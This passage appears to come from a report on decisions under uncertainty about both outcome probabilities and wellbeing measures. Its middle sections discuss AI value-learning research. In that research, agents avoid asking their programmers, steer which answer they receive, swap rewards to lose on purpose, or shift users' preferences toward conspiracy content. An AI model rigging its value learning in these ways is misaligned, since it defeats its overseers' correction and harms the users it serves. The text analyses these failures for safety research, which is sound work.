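The choice switches at a k of about 0.56. As k grows, the rule approaches the worst-case rule, with every degree of caution in between. But the rule requires credences in the candidate distributions, and someone who knows nothing about how an urn was filled may say she has none. Klibanoff and colleagues have in mind cases where some credences are available, such as when a manager hears different probabilities of success from several experts and knows roughly how far to trust each. The manager may still want to be more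 cautious with a 20 percent chance that one expert is right than with a 20 percent chance in a lottery.

A more permissive approach allows any action that has the highest expected value on at least one distribution in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that this would permit almost anything. If an action could have enormous effects in the distant future, small changes in the probability of those effects can move its expected value above or below that of nearly any alternative.

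### Ambiguity in decisions that affect many people

Public decisions often rest on ranges of probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is from 66 to 100 percent. Bradley discusses Rowe and Voorhoeve's view that a policymaker may count such ambiguity against a policy, whether it affects individual prospects or the distribution of wellbeing across society.

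Bradley tests this idea by extending an argument that John Harsanyi made in 1955. Harsanyi imagined an impartial and benevolent evaluator who knows the probabilities, and concluded that she would rank policies by the expected sum of wellbeing. Bradley drops the assumption that probabilities are known and imposes three conditions that are weaker than Harsanyi's:

- Swapping people's wellbeing levels within an outcome makes it neither better nor worse.
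- If one policy's outcome is at least as good as another's however uncertain events turn out, the policy is at least as good.
- If a policy is better for someone and worse for nobody, it is better overall, provided that the two policies don't differ in equality. It is enough that in every event their outcomes contain the same wellbeing levels in a different order, or that under both policies everyone is equally well off.

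He first shows that the value of a gamble cannot vary from person to person. Suppose a gamble is exactly as good for Jocelyn as a wellbeing of 4 for certain. One arrangement gives Jocelyn the gamble and Kit the certain 4, and a second swaps them. However the gamble turns out, both arrangements contain the same two wellbeing levels, so they are equally good overall. They are also equally good for Jocelyn. If one were better for Kit, it would have to be better overall, which it is not, so the gamble must be worth 4 to Kit as well.

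Suppose ambiguity is bad for both Jocelyn and Kit. Jocelyn gains one unit of wellbeing if a ball drawn from an urn is one colour, and Kit gains one if it is the other colour. Drawing from an urn with a known, even ratio is better for each of them than drawing from one with an unknown ratio, so by the third condition it is better overall. But exactly one of them wins whichever urn the ball comes from, so by the first two conditions the urns are equally good. To avoid the contradiction, the evaluator must hold that ambiguity makes no difference to how good a prospect is for a person. Bradley extends this to society by replacing each outcome with an equally good one in which everyone has the same wellbeing. Everyone then faces the same prospect, and since ambiguity doesn't matter to any of them, it cannot matter overall.

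Suppose a health ministry has a vaccine for a new disease that works only in people with one of two gene variants. Half the population carries each variant, but nobody knows which one the vaccine works with. The probability that it works in carriers of the first variant is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the worst-case probability of protection is 0.3 for everyone. Yet the ministry knows that exactly half the population will be protected, because a probability of 0.3 for one group means 0.7 for the other. A second vaccine will work in everyone or in nobody, with the same range of probabilities. Each person's prospects look the same as with the first vaccine, but the ministry doesn't know whether the second will protect the whole population or no one.

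A policymaker who is averse to ambiguity could therefore reject the third condition. Ambiguity that cancels out between people need not count against a policy, even if each of them would rather avoid it. Rowe and Voorhoeve make this criticism of a stronger version of the condition. Bradley replies that if ambiguity harms people, a benevolent evaluator needs a reason to ignore the harm when the distribution of wellbeing does not change.

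He finds the part of the condition about equal outcomes easier to give up, partly because ex post prioritarians such as Adler already reject it. Under their rule, they can reject a gamble from which everyone expects to gain, even if no one would end up better off than anyone else. Without this part, the argument still rules out ambiguity aversion about individual prospects but not about society as a whole, so the ministry could still be cautious about the second vaccine. The policymaker could also reject the second condition, but both the worst-case rule and the smooth rule depend on it.

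### Plans that change when information arrives

Bradley also reports an older objection from defenders of expected utility theory, that people who are averse to ambiguity make inconsistent plans and refuse free information. In the example of the urn with 30 red balls, a worst-case chooser starts out preferring a bet on black or yellow, which wins with probability 2/3, to a bet on red or yellow, which might win with a probability of only 1/3. Both bets win if the ball drawn is yellow. Suppose she learns that it is not yellow and is allowed to change her bet. If she updates every distribution in her set, the probability of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1 and that of black from 0 to 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so she switches to the bet on red or yellow.

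If she foresees this, she will expect to end up betting on red or yellow, the bet she rejected, so she would rather not be told whether the ball is yellow, even for free. The smooth rule with a square root leads to the same reversal if the urn is equally likely to contain 0 or 60 black balls.

One reply is that she should choose a plan at the start and keep to it. That makes her behavior consistent, but she has to carry out a bet she would now reject. In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider offered a different solution for the worst-case rule. They required the set of distributions to include every combination of a probability for the news and a distribution that would be possible after it. This removes the inconsistency as long as the order in which information arrives is fixed in advance.

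In the urn, however, it requires a distribution under which every ball is red, although the chooser knows that only 30 of them are. The worst-case probability of black or yellow then falls to 0, so she prefers red or yellow from the start, which is the opposite of the choice the rule was meant to explain. The objection therefore applies most strongly to policies that governments revise as evidence comes in, and not at all to a single choice when no further evidence is expected.

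### How outcome uncertainty resolves

Uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty about the distribution usually shrink as events unfold. A patient recovers or doesn't, and a run of results shows which success rate is more likely. If A succeeds in 14 of 20 cases, that result is about 879 times as likely with a success rate of 0.7 as with one of 0.3.

Results also make it possible to score forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the true rate is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 will average 0.21 over many cases, and one who says 0.3 will average 0.37. No forecast scores better on average than the true rate, so forecasters have no reason to exaggerate or hedge.

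Feedback is weaker for some outcomes. Nobody observes what would have happened if a different action had been taken, although randomised trials can estimate this for groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that feedback is much harder to get about effects in the distant future, so it is unclear how to tell which methods predict them well.

Chance also averages out over many people if their results are independent. Suppose A has a known success rate of 0.7 and success is worth 7. The expected score is 4.9, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 for one person but only about 0.03 for the average of 10,000 people. Uncertainty about the rate does not average out, because the same rate applies to everyone. If the rate could be 0.3 or 0.7, the average for 10,000 people will be close to either 2.1 or 4.9. Errors can even build up when each prediction depends on the one before.

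An error in the wellbeing measure may persist through all of this. After 10,000 treatments, a hospital would know A's success rate very precisely, but it would still have no event to test the choice between H and D against. Random mistakes in people's survey answers would average out, but a measure that overstates the value of success by 3 does so for every patient who recovers.

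## One formula for both uncertainties

The worked example treated the correct measure as independent of A's success rate. This lets an analyst average the measures and the success rates separately, then multiply the results. If the two are not independent, a decision-maker with the same even split between H and D, and between 0.3 and 0.7, may have to choose B instead of A.

### The joint formula

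Let m stand for a candidate wellbeing measure and t for a candidate outcome distribution. A decision-maker who is unsure about both needs a credence P(m,t) in each pair. The score of an action is then

V(a) = Σₘ Σₜ Σₓ P(m,t) · pₜ(x|a) · W(wₘ(x))

This is the original scoring formula averaged over the pairs, where wₘ(x) stands for everyone's wellbeing in x on measure m. In the worked example, P(m,t) was 0.25 for each of the four pairs.

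P(m,t) contains more information than separate credences in the measures and the distributions. One person might think all four pairs are equally likely. Another might be sure that either H goes with 0.3 or D goes with 0.7, and have no idea which. Both are evenly divided about the measure and evenly divided about the success rate, but the formula can give them different advice. (It also adds numbers from different measures, so it assumes that they share a unit.)

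Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, proposed a very similar model for an AI system that is unsure what humanity would want it to do. In their model, each possible world determines which "morality" is correct and, together with the system's strategy, determines the outcome. A world therefore corresponds to a pair (m,t), except that the outcome is certain given the world and the strategy. The strategy cannot affect which morality is correct. The joint formula has the same restriction, since P(m,t) does not depend on a.

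### Dewey's and Bostrom's formulas

Researchers who work on AI came to this structure through a practical problem. Human values seem too complex to write into a program, so a machine might have to learn them while it acts. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed giving it a pool of possible utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every way things could go. As the LessWrong page *value learning* explains, each function gets a probability that depends on the interaction history, which is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations. The agent considers every history that could follow from an action and, according to *value learners and wireheading*, picks the action with the highest expected utility. In simplified notation, the score of an action is

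Σₕ P(h | past, a) · Σᵤ P(U | h) · U(h)

Here h is a complete history, and P(h | past, a) is its probability given what has happened so far and the action a. U(h) is the value of h under utility function U, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function given h.

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes how the philosopher Nick Bostrom adapted this proposal in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's agent estimates which world it is in and how likely each utility function is to be correct in that world. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes this as one prior over worlds and another over values conditional on worlds. With ω for a possible world and e for the evidence so far, the score is

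Σω P(ω | e, a) · Σᵤ P(C(U) | ω) · U(ω)

In Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), C(U) is the claim that U is the correct utility function. For Bostrom, this means that U meets a "value criterion" that the designers choose. One of his examples is to realise the values described in a particular envelope. An agent with this goal could learn a lot about what to do, but its goal would stay the same. According to Petersen, Bostrom accepts that learning changes only the agent's beliefs about its goal.

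Neither formula has a term for individual people or their wellbeing. U(h) and U(ω) take the place of W(wₘ(x)). The order of calculation also differs. The joint formula starts with a measure and a distribution and then predicts outcomes, whereas Dewey and Bostrom start with a history or a world and then ask which utility function would be correct in it. Either order is valid, because the probability that two things are both true does not depend on which we consider first.

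Dewey's probabilities for the utility functions depend only on what the agent does and observes, while Bostrom's can also depend on facts the agent never observes, such as the contents of an unopened envelope. This difference matters when the agent can influence what it will be told about its values.

### When the uncertainties separate

If the correct measure is independent of the correct distribution, then P(m,t) = P(m) · P(t), and the formula splits into two averages for each outcome:

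V(a) = Σₓ [Σₜ P(t) · pₜ(x|a)] · [Σₘ P(m) · W(wₘ(x))]

The first bracket is the predictive distribution, p̄(x|a). The second is the outcome's average value across the measures, W̄(x). Forecasters could therefore work out one probability for each outcome while ethicists work out one value for it, and neither group would need to know how uncertain the other was.

If W is a plain sum, W̄(x) is the total wellbeing in x on the mean measure, so the analyst can average the measures first. This shortcut fails for a prioritarian, who has to apply W on each measure before averaging. On the square-root rule, success is worth about 3.16 on H and 2 on D, an average of 2.58. The shortcut instead takes the square root of 7, the wellbeing from success on the mean measure, which gives 2.65. If the alternative were a wellbeing of 6.8 for certain, with a square root of 2.61, success would rank above it on the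 shortcut but below it on the full formula.

The encyclopedia entry *Moral uncertainty*, by Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes an extreme case of independence. An agent's correct utility function depends on how a fair quantum coin landed inside a sealed box, which explosives then destroyed. If the agent can never find out how the coin landed, it will behave as if it had a single, certain utility function. The coin has no connection to anything the agent could bring about or observe, so by the separation result only the average of the two possible utility functions affects its choices.

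Some methods build in the assumption that the two uncertainties are independent. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes testing how an AI system makes decisions by simulating many possible futures. Duffey's formula draws the state of the world and the value parameters separately, so the state of the world is never evidence about which values are correct, no matter how many futures one simulates. Duffey also allows evaluators to draw the sources of uncertainty jointly, but they would then have to specify how the sources are connected.

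### The covariance term

Without independence, the average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance. Covariance is positive if two quantities tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Applying this to each outcome and adding up gives

V(a) = Σₓ p̄(x|a) · W̄(x) + Σₓ Cov( pₜ(x|a), W(wₘ(x)) )

Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.3 if H is correct and 0.7 if D is correct. The decision-maker still has equal credence in H and D.

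| Correct measure | Credence | Probability that A succeeds | Value of success | Score of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4 | 2.8 |
| **Mean** | | **0.5** | **7** | **2.9** |

The covariance for success is 2.9 − 0.5 × 7 = −0.6. Failure is worth 0 on both measures, so it adds nothing. A's score falls from 3.5 to 2.9 because A is more likely to succeed when success is worth less. B still scores 3, so B is now better. With the opposite pairing, 0.7 with H and 0.3 with D, the covariance would be +0.6 and A would score 4.1.

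Bostrom's order of calculation gives the same result. The probability that A succeeds is 0.5. Success would be evidence for D, because A succeeds more often if D is correct. Given success, the probability of H is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, so success is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. Multiplying this by the probability of success gives 0.5 × 5.8 = 2.9.

In practice, the analyst can avoid calculating covariances by using a separate predictive distribution for each measure. She would ask the forecasters how likely A is to succeed if H is correct, and how likely if D is correct, then average A's scores under the two measures. The questions may sound odd to a forecaster, but a single overall probability of success doesn't show how A's chance of success depends on which measure is correct.

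The analyst can check whether dependence could change the decision before estimating how strong the dependence is. A covariance can never be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. In the example these are 0.2 for the probability of success and 3 for its value, so dependence can move A's score by at most 0.6 in either direction. If A led B by more than 0.6 under independence, it would win whatever the dependence. Its lead is only 0.5, so dependence could change the choice. If the separate credences stay at one half, B wins only if the decision-maker is more than about 92 percent sure that the correct pair is either H with 0.3 or D with 0.7.

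The correction is zero if the decision-maker is certain of the measure or certain of the distribution. It also does not depend on each measure's zero point. Adding 5 to both outcomes' values on H changes the covariance to −1.1 for success and +0.5 for failure, but the sum is still −0.6. The covariance for a single outcome therefore means little by itself.

### Facts that bear on both

A treatment's success rate does not seem to be evidence about whether felt experience is what makes a life go well. Dependence between the two uncertainties is more plausible when doubt about the measure is partly factual. Suppose a hearing implant works with probability 0.7 in people who lost their hearing recently and 0.3 in people who lost it long ago. Restored hearing is worth 10 to the first group, who miss it more, and 4 to the second. For a patient who is equally likely to belong to either group, the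 implant's expected value is 4.1, but multiplying the average probability by the average worth would give 3.5.

This dependence comes from describing the outcome only as "hearing restored". If the analyst also lists the patient's history and preferences, she knows the value of each outcome, and the probabilities already reflect the connection, so the covariance is zero. But estimating the covariance is often easier than predicting everything that matters about a person.

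Advice can also make the two uncertainties dependent on each other. Suppose one doctor says that A has a 0.3 chance of success and that H is the right measure, while another says that the chance is 0.7 and that D is the right measure. A patient who thinks that one of them is right about both questions, but doesn't know which, should give A a score of 2.9. If she averages their forecasts and their judgements of value separately, she will give it 3.5, as though each doctor might be right about one question and wrong about the other.

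If a machine learns its values by asking questions, leaving out the covariance can remove its reason to ask. Armstrong shows this with an example called "Cake or Death". An agent has equal credence in two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which utility function is correct. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, which scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks and acts on the answer, it scores either 1 or 3, for an average of 2, so Bostrom's formula favors asking.

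Armstrong warns that people often replace P(C(U) | ω) in this formula with the probability that U is correct given only the agent's evidence and action. The agent then uses its current, divided values to judge the cake it would bake after hearing "cake". Asking scores only 1 under this version, so the agent does not ask. The original formula scores asking 1 higher, and that difference is exactly the covariance, because an agent that has asked bakes cakes only when cakes are what matters.

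Armstrong's next example changes the dependence between the two uncertainties but not the credences for each. The agent can make three of whichever thing is easy or one of the other, and it will learn which is easy before acting. With no further information, it makes the easy thing and expects a score of 1.5. Then it learns from a reliable source that the correct value is the hard one. It still has equal credence in cake and death, but the easy thing is now worth nothing, so its best option is to make one of the hard thing, for a score of 1.

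### Evidence that an agent can steer

An ordinary reasoner who expected the source to say this would already believe it, so avoiding the conversation would not help. But designers might build an agent whose values depend on what people actually tell it. Suppose the agent in the first example knows its programmers would answer "cake", but its values stay evenly divided until it hears the answer. Asking leads to one cake and a score of 1, while not asking leads to three deaths and a score of 1.5, so the agent does not ask. Bostrom's formula permits this because whether the agent heard an answer is a fact about the world.

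To rule this out, Armstrong first requires that no action change the agent's expected credence in any utility function. The agent can still learn, but it cannot predict the direction in which its credences will move. The example about easy and hard options shows that this is not enough, since expected credences there stay at one half whether or not the agent listens. He therefore requires the same condition to hold given any fact h:

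E[ P(C(U) | h, a) ] = P(C(U) | h)

If hearing the source would make the agent certain that the easy option is wrong, the agent must already be certain of that.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, developed these ideas for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to maximise a numerical reward. They define a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after each complete history h. An environment, μ, specifies how likely each observation is after anything the agent might do. They then define two conditions:

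- A process is unriggable if, from any point on, the expected reward function at the end is the same whatever policy the agent follows. That is, Σₕ P(h | π) · Σᵣ P(R | h) · R does not depend on the policy π.
- A process is uninfluenceable if all it does is learn facts about the environment. That is, there are fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that P(R | h) = Σμ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so that goal yields a reward of 10, compared with 1 for the goal of becoming a doctor.

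| What the child believes about the parents' answers | Learning process |
|---|---|
| They agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child learns the same thing from either of them. If all four combinations are equally likely, each parent has an even chance of saying "banker", so choosing whom to ask does not change the expected goal. But when the parents would disagree, that choice determines the child's goal. A child who knows in advance what each will say is then just picking a goal by choosing whom to ask.

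Riggable processes can lead to choices that are worse on every candidate reward function. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process will never choose a policy that is certain to be worse on every candidate, and that every riggable process can produce such a choice under some relabeling of its reward functions.

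An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin determines whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the coin lands, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent will swap the rewards and lose.

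An unriggable process fixes the average reward function, but if the process is influenceable, the agent can still change the covariance between rewards and outcomes. Suppose an agent always loses on purpose. White and black each win half the time, and each reward function has a probability of one half, so the product of the averages contributes 0.5 with or without the swap. Without the swap, the losing side is always the one the agent should have helped, so the covariance is −0.5 and the total is 0. With the swap, the covariance is +0.5 and the total is 1.

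An uninfluenceable process prevents both because it fits the joint formula exactly. R replaces the measure, μ replaces the outcome distribution, and each pair has probability P(μ) · P(R | μ), which no action can change.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process that leads to the same behavior, if one allows enough possible environments. This is only partly reassuring, because the construction can use reward functions that nobody proposed as goals. For the child who thinks all four combinations are equally likely, one such function is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, although the original process was supposed to choose between the two careers.

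They tested the difference in a small simulated grid. An agent could collect money, worth 10 on the banker's reward function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 on the doctor's, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. It could also visit either parent to ask which career was right. When it knew that both would say "doctor", it avoided them and went for the money. It valued this policy at 4.9 because it still gave each career an even chance of being right. On the doctor's reward function, which both parents would have chosen, the policy was worth −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have been worth 0.9.

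To remedy this, Armstrong and colleagues define the correct reward function by what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. They compare telling an agent to follow the instructions that will be in an envelope in an hour with telling it to follow those that would have been there if nobody had switched it on. The agent can write its own instructions in the first case, but in the second it learns nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been in the envelope. In the grid, the default was to ask the mother, so an agent that knew what she would say acted on it without visiting her.

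This remedy makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the designers must choose the default policy. If they chose badly, the agent would pursue the wrong goal, even though it wouldn't try to influence anyone. The designers also give up some control, since a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

*Superintelligence 21* gives a simpler example, in which an owner says "friendly" when she approves of what an AI system does. A system that treats the word as evidence of something else it is optimizing for gains nothing by tricking her into saying it, because the trick makes the word worse evidence. In the discussion below the summary, a reader objects that saying the word also adds an example to the training data, so a system could just as well learn to make her say it. Both can be right about different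 systems, so calling a system a value learner does not guarantee that its learning process is uninfluenceable.

### Actions that change what people want

An agent that cannot influence its evidence can still change the preferences of the people it serves. If Adler and Decancq are right to count preferences as part of an outcome, the predictive distribution can include these changes. But an outcome may then contain both a person's earlier and later preferences, and the wellbeing measure has to specify which of them count.

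*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem by giving each person a cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate what happens. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the rest of the world. In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values being shown them at −100 before he sees any, and at +100 after he has seen them and become a conspiracy theorist.

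One objective scores each step by what Bob wants at that time. Showing him conspiracy theories for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time come closest to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The alternative is to score every step by what Bob wanted at the start. Showing him conspiracy theories then scores −300, so this objective favors leaving him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it favors showing him such material indefinitely, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in".

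One could treat these objectives as two candidate measures in the joint formula. Suppose their units match and leaving Bob alone scores 0 on both. Then the longer the system plans ahead, the less credence in scoring by his current wants it needs to justify changing him. Over three steps, the formula favors showing him conspiracy theories if that credence is above 75 percent. Over ten steps, the scores are +800 and −1,000, so the threshold falls to about 56 percent.

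Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics alone may not determine which objective is right. They describe a case with the same numbers as Bob's but a different story, in which the influence can seem desirable. Someone who comes to love a subject after being made to study it might endorse the change as Bob endorses his, though many people would judge the two cases differently. They also compare eight objectives for choosing actions when preferences can change. Each either rewards influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing.

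## The problem of a common unit across wellbeing measures

The 75 percent threshold in Bob's case holds only if a point on one objective is worth as much as a point on the other. If a point for his current wants were worth two points on the other objective, the threshold would fall to 60 percent. Any average over measures depends on such an exchange rate, and someone who knew every outcome in advance would still have to choose the rate.

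### Rescaling one measure

In the worked example, success is worth 10 on H and 4 on D, and B gives 3 for certain on both. If we multiply every value on D by a positive number k, then with a 0.5 chance of success, A scores 2k on D and B scores 3k, so B is still better. The size of k wouldn't matter at any other probability of success either, because k multiplies both scores. Someone who is sure of D can therefore average over the possible outcomes without knowing what a unit on D is worth.

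Someone who is divided between H and D does have to ask. With equal credence in each,

V(A) = 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2k = 2.5 + k

V(B) = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3k = 1.5 + 1.5k

A is better if k is below 2, and B is better if k is above 2. The earlier result of 3.5 against 3 assumed that k is 1. But D has the same content at every k, just as a distance is the same in miles and in kilometres. Evidence that D is correct would therefore not show which k to use.

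Only the size of the unit matters here, because adding a constant to every value on D would raise both actions' scores equally. The size matters only if the measures disagree about which action is better. For example, if A succeeds with probability 0.3 when H is correct and 0.7 when D is correct, A ties with B on H and loses to it on D, so B is better at every k.

### Probability and scale enter as a product

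Fallenstein and Stiennon prove a general version of this result for their model of an AI system that is unsure which morality is correct. The system picks the strategy with the highest expected utility, Σω P(ω) · u_m(x), where m is the correct morality in world ω, u_m is the utility function of that morality, and x is the outcome in that world.

They begin by splitting each utility function into a scale and a shape. Let low(m) be the lowest value that u_m gives to any outcome, and let scale(m) be the distance from there to the highest. Then

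norm_m(x) = (u_m(x) − low(m)) / scale(m)

runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and u_m(x) = scale(m) · norm_m(x) + low(m). Substituting this into the expected utility gives

Σω P(ω) · scale(m) · norm_m(x) + Σω P(ω) · low(m)

The strategy cannot affect which morality is correct, so the second sum is the same for every strategy and can be dropped. Dividing the first sum by Σω P(ω) · scale(m), which is also the same for every strategy, makes the weights add up to 1 without changing the ranking. The total weight of all the worlds in which m is correct is then

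L(m) = P(m) · scale(m) / Σₘ′ P(m′) · scale(m′)

Fallenstein and Stiennon call the product of a morality's probability and its scale its "loudness". Probability and scale affect the choice only through this product, so a morality with probability 0.1 and a range of 90 points is as loud as one with probability 0.9 and a range of 10 points.

The probabilities of worlds given a morality keep their ordinary meaning, because rescaling a morality multiplies the weight of all its worlds by the same factor and leaves their relative weights unchanged. In the worked example, changing the units of H does not affect the chance that A succeeds if H is correct. Evidence about the measures also works as usual, so an observation that is twice as likely if H is correct as if D is correct doubles H's loudness relative to D's.

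When both measures run from 0 to 1, A scores 0.5 on each, while B scores 0.3 on H and 0.75 on D. The table shows how the choice between A and B depends on loudness.

| How the measures are scaled | Loudness of H | Loudness of D | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units (ranges of 10 and 4) | 10/14 | 4/14 | 0.5 | 0.429 |
| Both from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.525 |

A ranks higher with raw units and B ranks higher with equal ranges, although the decision-maker's credences are the same in both rows. The ranking switches when H's loudness is 5/9.

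H's loudness of 10/14 depends on which distance counts as 1, so it doesn't mean that anyone is 71 percent confident in H. If the step from failure to B's result counted as 1, H and D would each have a loudness of one half in the raw units, because that step is 3 on both measures. A would still be better.

One objection to merging probability with scale is that it discards people's useful intuitions about how probable a hypothesis is. Fallenstein and Stiennon reply that it is much less clear that people have intuitions about how strong one morality's preferences are compared with another's. The difficulty is greater for a machine that is learning what someone else wants. It uses utility functions only to describe that person's choices, so there may be no sense in which she wants things twice as strongly on one hypothesis as on another. Fallenstein and Stiennon suggest choosing the loudnesses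 directly, which leaves one choice instead of two but gives no guidance on how to make it.

### The two-envelopes problem

The same difficulty can make an average seem to favor each of two opposite choices. This resembles an old puzzle about two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one and may then switch. If yours contains x, the other seems equally likely to contain x/2 or 2x, which averages 1.25x, so it seems you should switch. But after switching, you could use the same reasoning to justify switching back. The mistake is to treat x as the same amount in both cases. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, switching gains you $10 if you have the smaller amount and loses you $10 if you have the larger, so the average gain is zero.

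The moral version concerns moral weights, which are numbers for how much one being's experiences count compared with another's. Suppose you can spare either one human or a hundred chickens from an illness. You have equal credence in the view that sparing the chickens is worth 0.1 times as much as sparing the human and the view that it is worth 10 times as much.

| Unit held fixed | Value of sparing the human | Value of sparing the chickens | Better choice |
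|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing the human = 1 | 1 | 0.1 or 10, mean 5.05 | Chickens |
| Sparing the chickens = 1 | 10 or 0.1, mean 5.05 | 1 | Human |

Moving from the first row to the second multiplies every value on one view by 10 and divides every value on the other by 10. This makes the first view's influence relative to the second 100 times as large, while your credence in each stays at one half.

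An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that this problem can be solved when the uncertainty is factual but not when it is moral. In its factual example, you can create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute, and you are sure that happiness is the number of neurons firing per second in certain parts of the brain. Scientists have measured this in humans, and the human has 1 in some unit. The two elephants together are equally likely to have 0.5 or 2, so their expected happiness is 1.25 and you should create them. You will get the same answer whichever option you start from, because neurons firing per second provide a unit that does not depend on which possibility is true. If scientists had instead measured elephants and were unsure about humans, the human could come out ahead.

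In the moral example, you know all about both brains but are unsure how much they count. The two elephants matter half as much as the human on one view and twice as much on the other. If the human counts as 1 on both views, the elephants again average 1.25. But you could multiply every value on the first view by 1,000 without changing what that view recommends, and the averages would then be 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants.

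One response is that much of the uncertainty about moral weights is factual. Someone who is sure that pain matters in proportion to its intensity, but unsure how intense a chicken's pain is, uses only one measure and is missing a fact. Her uncertainty counts as factual under the test from the start of the report, because it would disappear if she knew exactly what the chicken felt. Some people would still be uncertain with that knowledge, because they are unsure whether intensity is all that matters.

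The essay on Reducing Suffering recommends replacing averages over moral weights with an imagined "moral parliament", in which a faction for each view bargains over how to divide one's time and money. This works best when there is something to divide. Someone who can press only one of two buttons cannot give each faction part of what it wants, although one faction could give way in return for a later concession. The bargain would also depend on what happens if the factions fail to agree, which the parliament's designer would have to specify.

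### Giving each measure an equal say

If nothing determines the exchange rate, one could still prevent a measure from dominating just because of the unit it happens to use. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed doing this separately for each decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his rule says that the gap between the best and worst available options should be equal on every theory. In the worked example, the gap between A and B is 2 points on H and 1 point on D. The gaps are equal when k is 2, and A and B then tie.

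With two options and two measures that disagree, Lockhart's rule gives a tie when the credences are equal. When the credences are unequal, it favors the option ranked higher by the measure with more credence, no matter how much is at stake on the other measure. The rule therefore ignores differences in stakes, which averaging was meant to take into account. For example, a 51 percent credence that option A is slightly better would outweigh a 49 percent credence that it would be a disaster.

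Lockhart's exchange rate also changes from one decision to the next, so following it can make people worse off on every measure. Suppose someone with equal credence in H and D can do nothing, give up 2 points on H to gain 1 on D, or lose 10 points on H for no gain. Because of the last option, the gap between the best and worst options is 10 points on H but only 1 on D. Losing 2 points on H therefore counts as 0.2 and gaining 1 point on D counts as 1, so she accepts the trade. She then faces the same decision with H and D swapped, and accepts again. She ends up 1 point worse off on both measures than if she had done nothing both times.

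A fixed exchange rate avoids this. One could set it by giving each measure the same range over all possible outcomes, as in the second row of the loudness table. But a measure on which wellbeing can rise without limit has no best outcome and so no range. A defender could restrict the method to bounded measures, such as the health scale that runs from dying young to 90 healthy years, or to outcomes on a specified list.

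The ranking of A and B can then depend on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the analyst adds an outcome worth 10 on H and 8 on D, which neither A nor B could bring about. D's range rises from 4 to 8, so k falls from 2.5 to 1.25 and A becomes better than B.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have instead proposed equalising the variance, which is the average squared distance from a measure's mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this has formal properties that fit the idea of giving each theory influence in proportion to its credence, and it can handle some theories without upper or lower limits. However, there are infinitely many possible options, and the variance depends on how much weight each one gets. In the worked example, if success, failure and B's result have equal weight, k is about 2.47 and B is better. If success has a weight of 0.1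 and the other two have 0.45 each, k is about 1.82 and A is better. According to the encyclopedia, there may be no principled way to choose the weights.

*Uncertain Values* (Riedener 2021) makes the more basic objection that methods of this kind ignore what a theory values. Suppose someone is sure that pleasure is good but unsure whether beauty is good too. Intuitively, a given pleasure is worth the same in either case, and more is at stake if beauty also counts. If pleasure and beauty can each contribute up to 10 points, the theory that counts only pleasure has a range of 10 and the theory that counts both has a range of 20. Equalising the ranges at 10 would make a given pleasure worth half as much if beauty were good too.

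MacAskill and colleagues would equalize variance only across theories that have no other basis for comparison. Riedener thinks this is ad hoc. If nothing about two theories makes them comparable, a convenient formula does not make them so. It is also not obvious why wellbeing measures should have equal influence. Equal votes are fair to voters, but a measure has no interests, so giving it less influence wrongs nobody.

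### Fixing the unit with a shared experience

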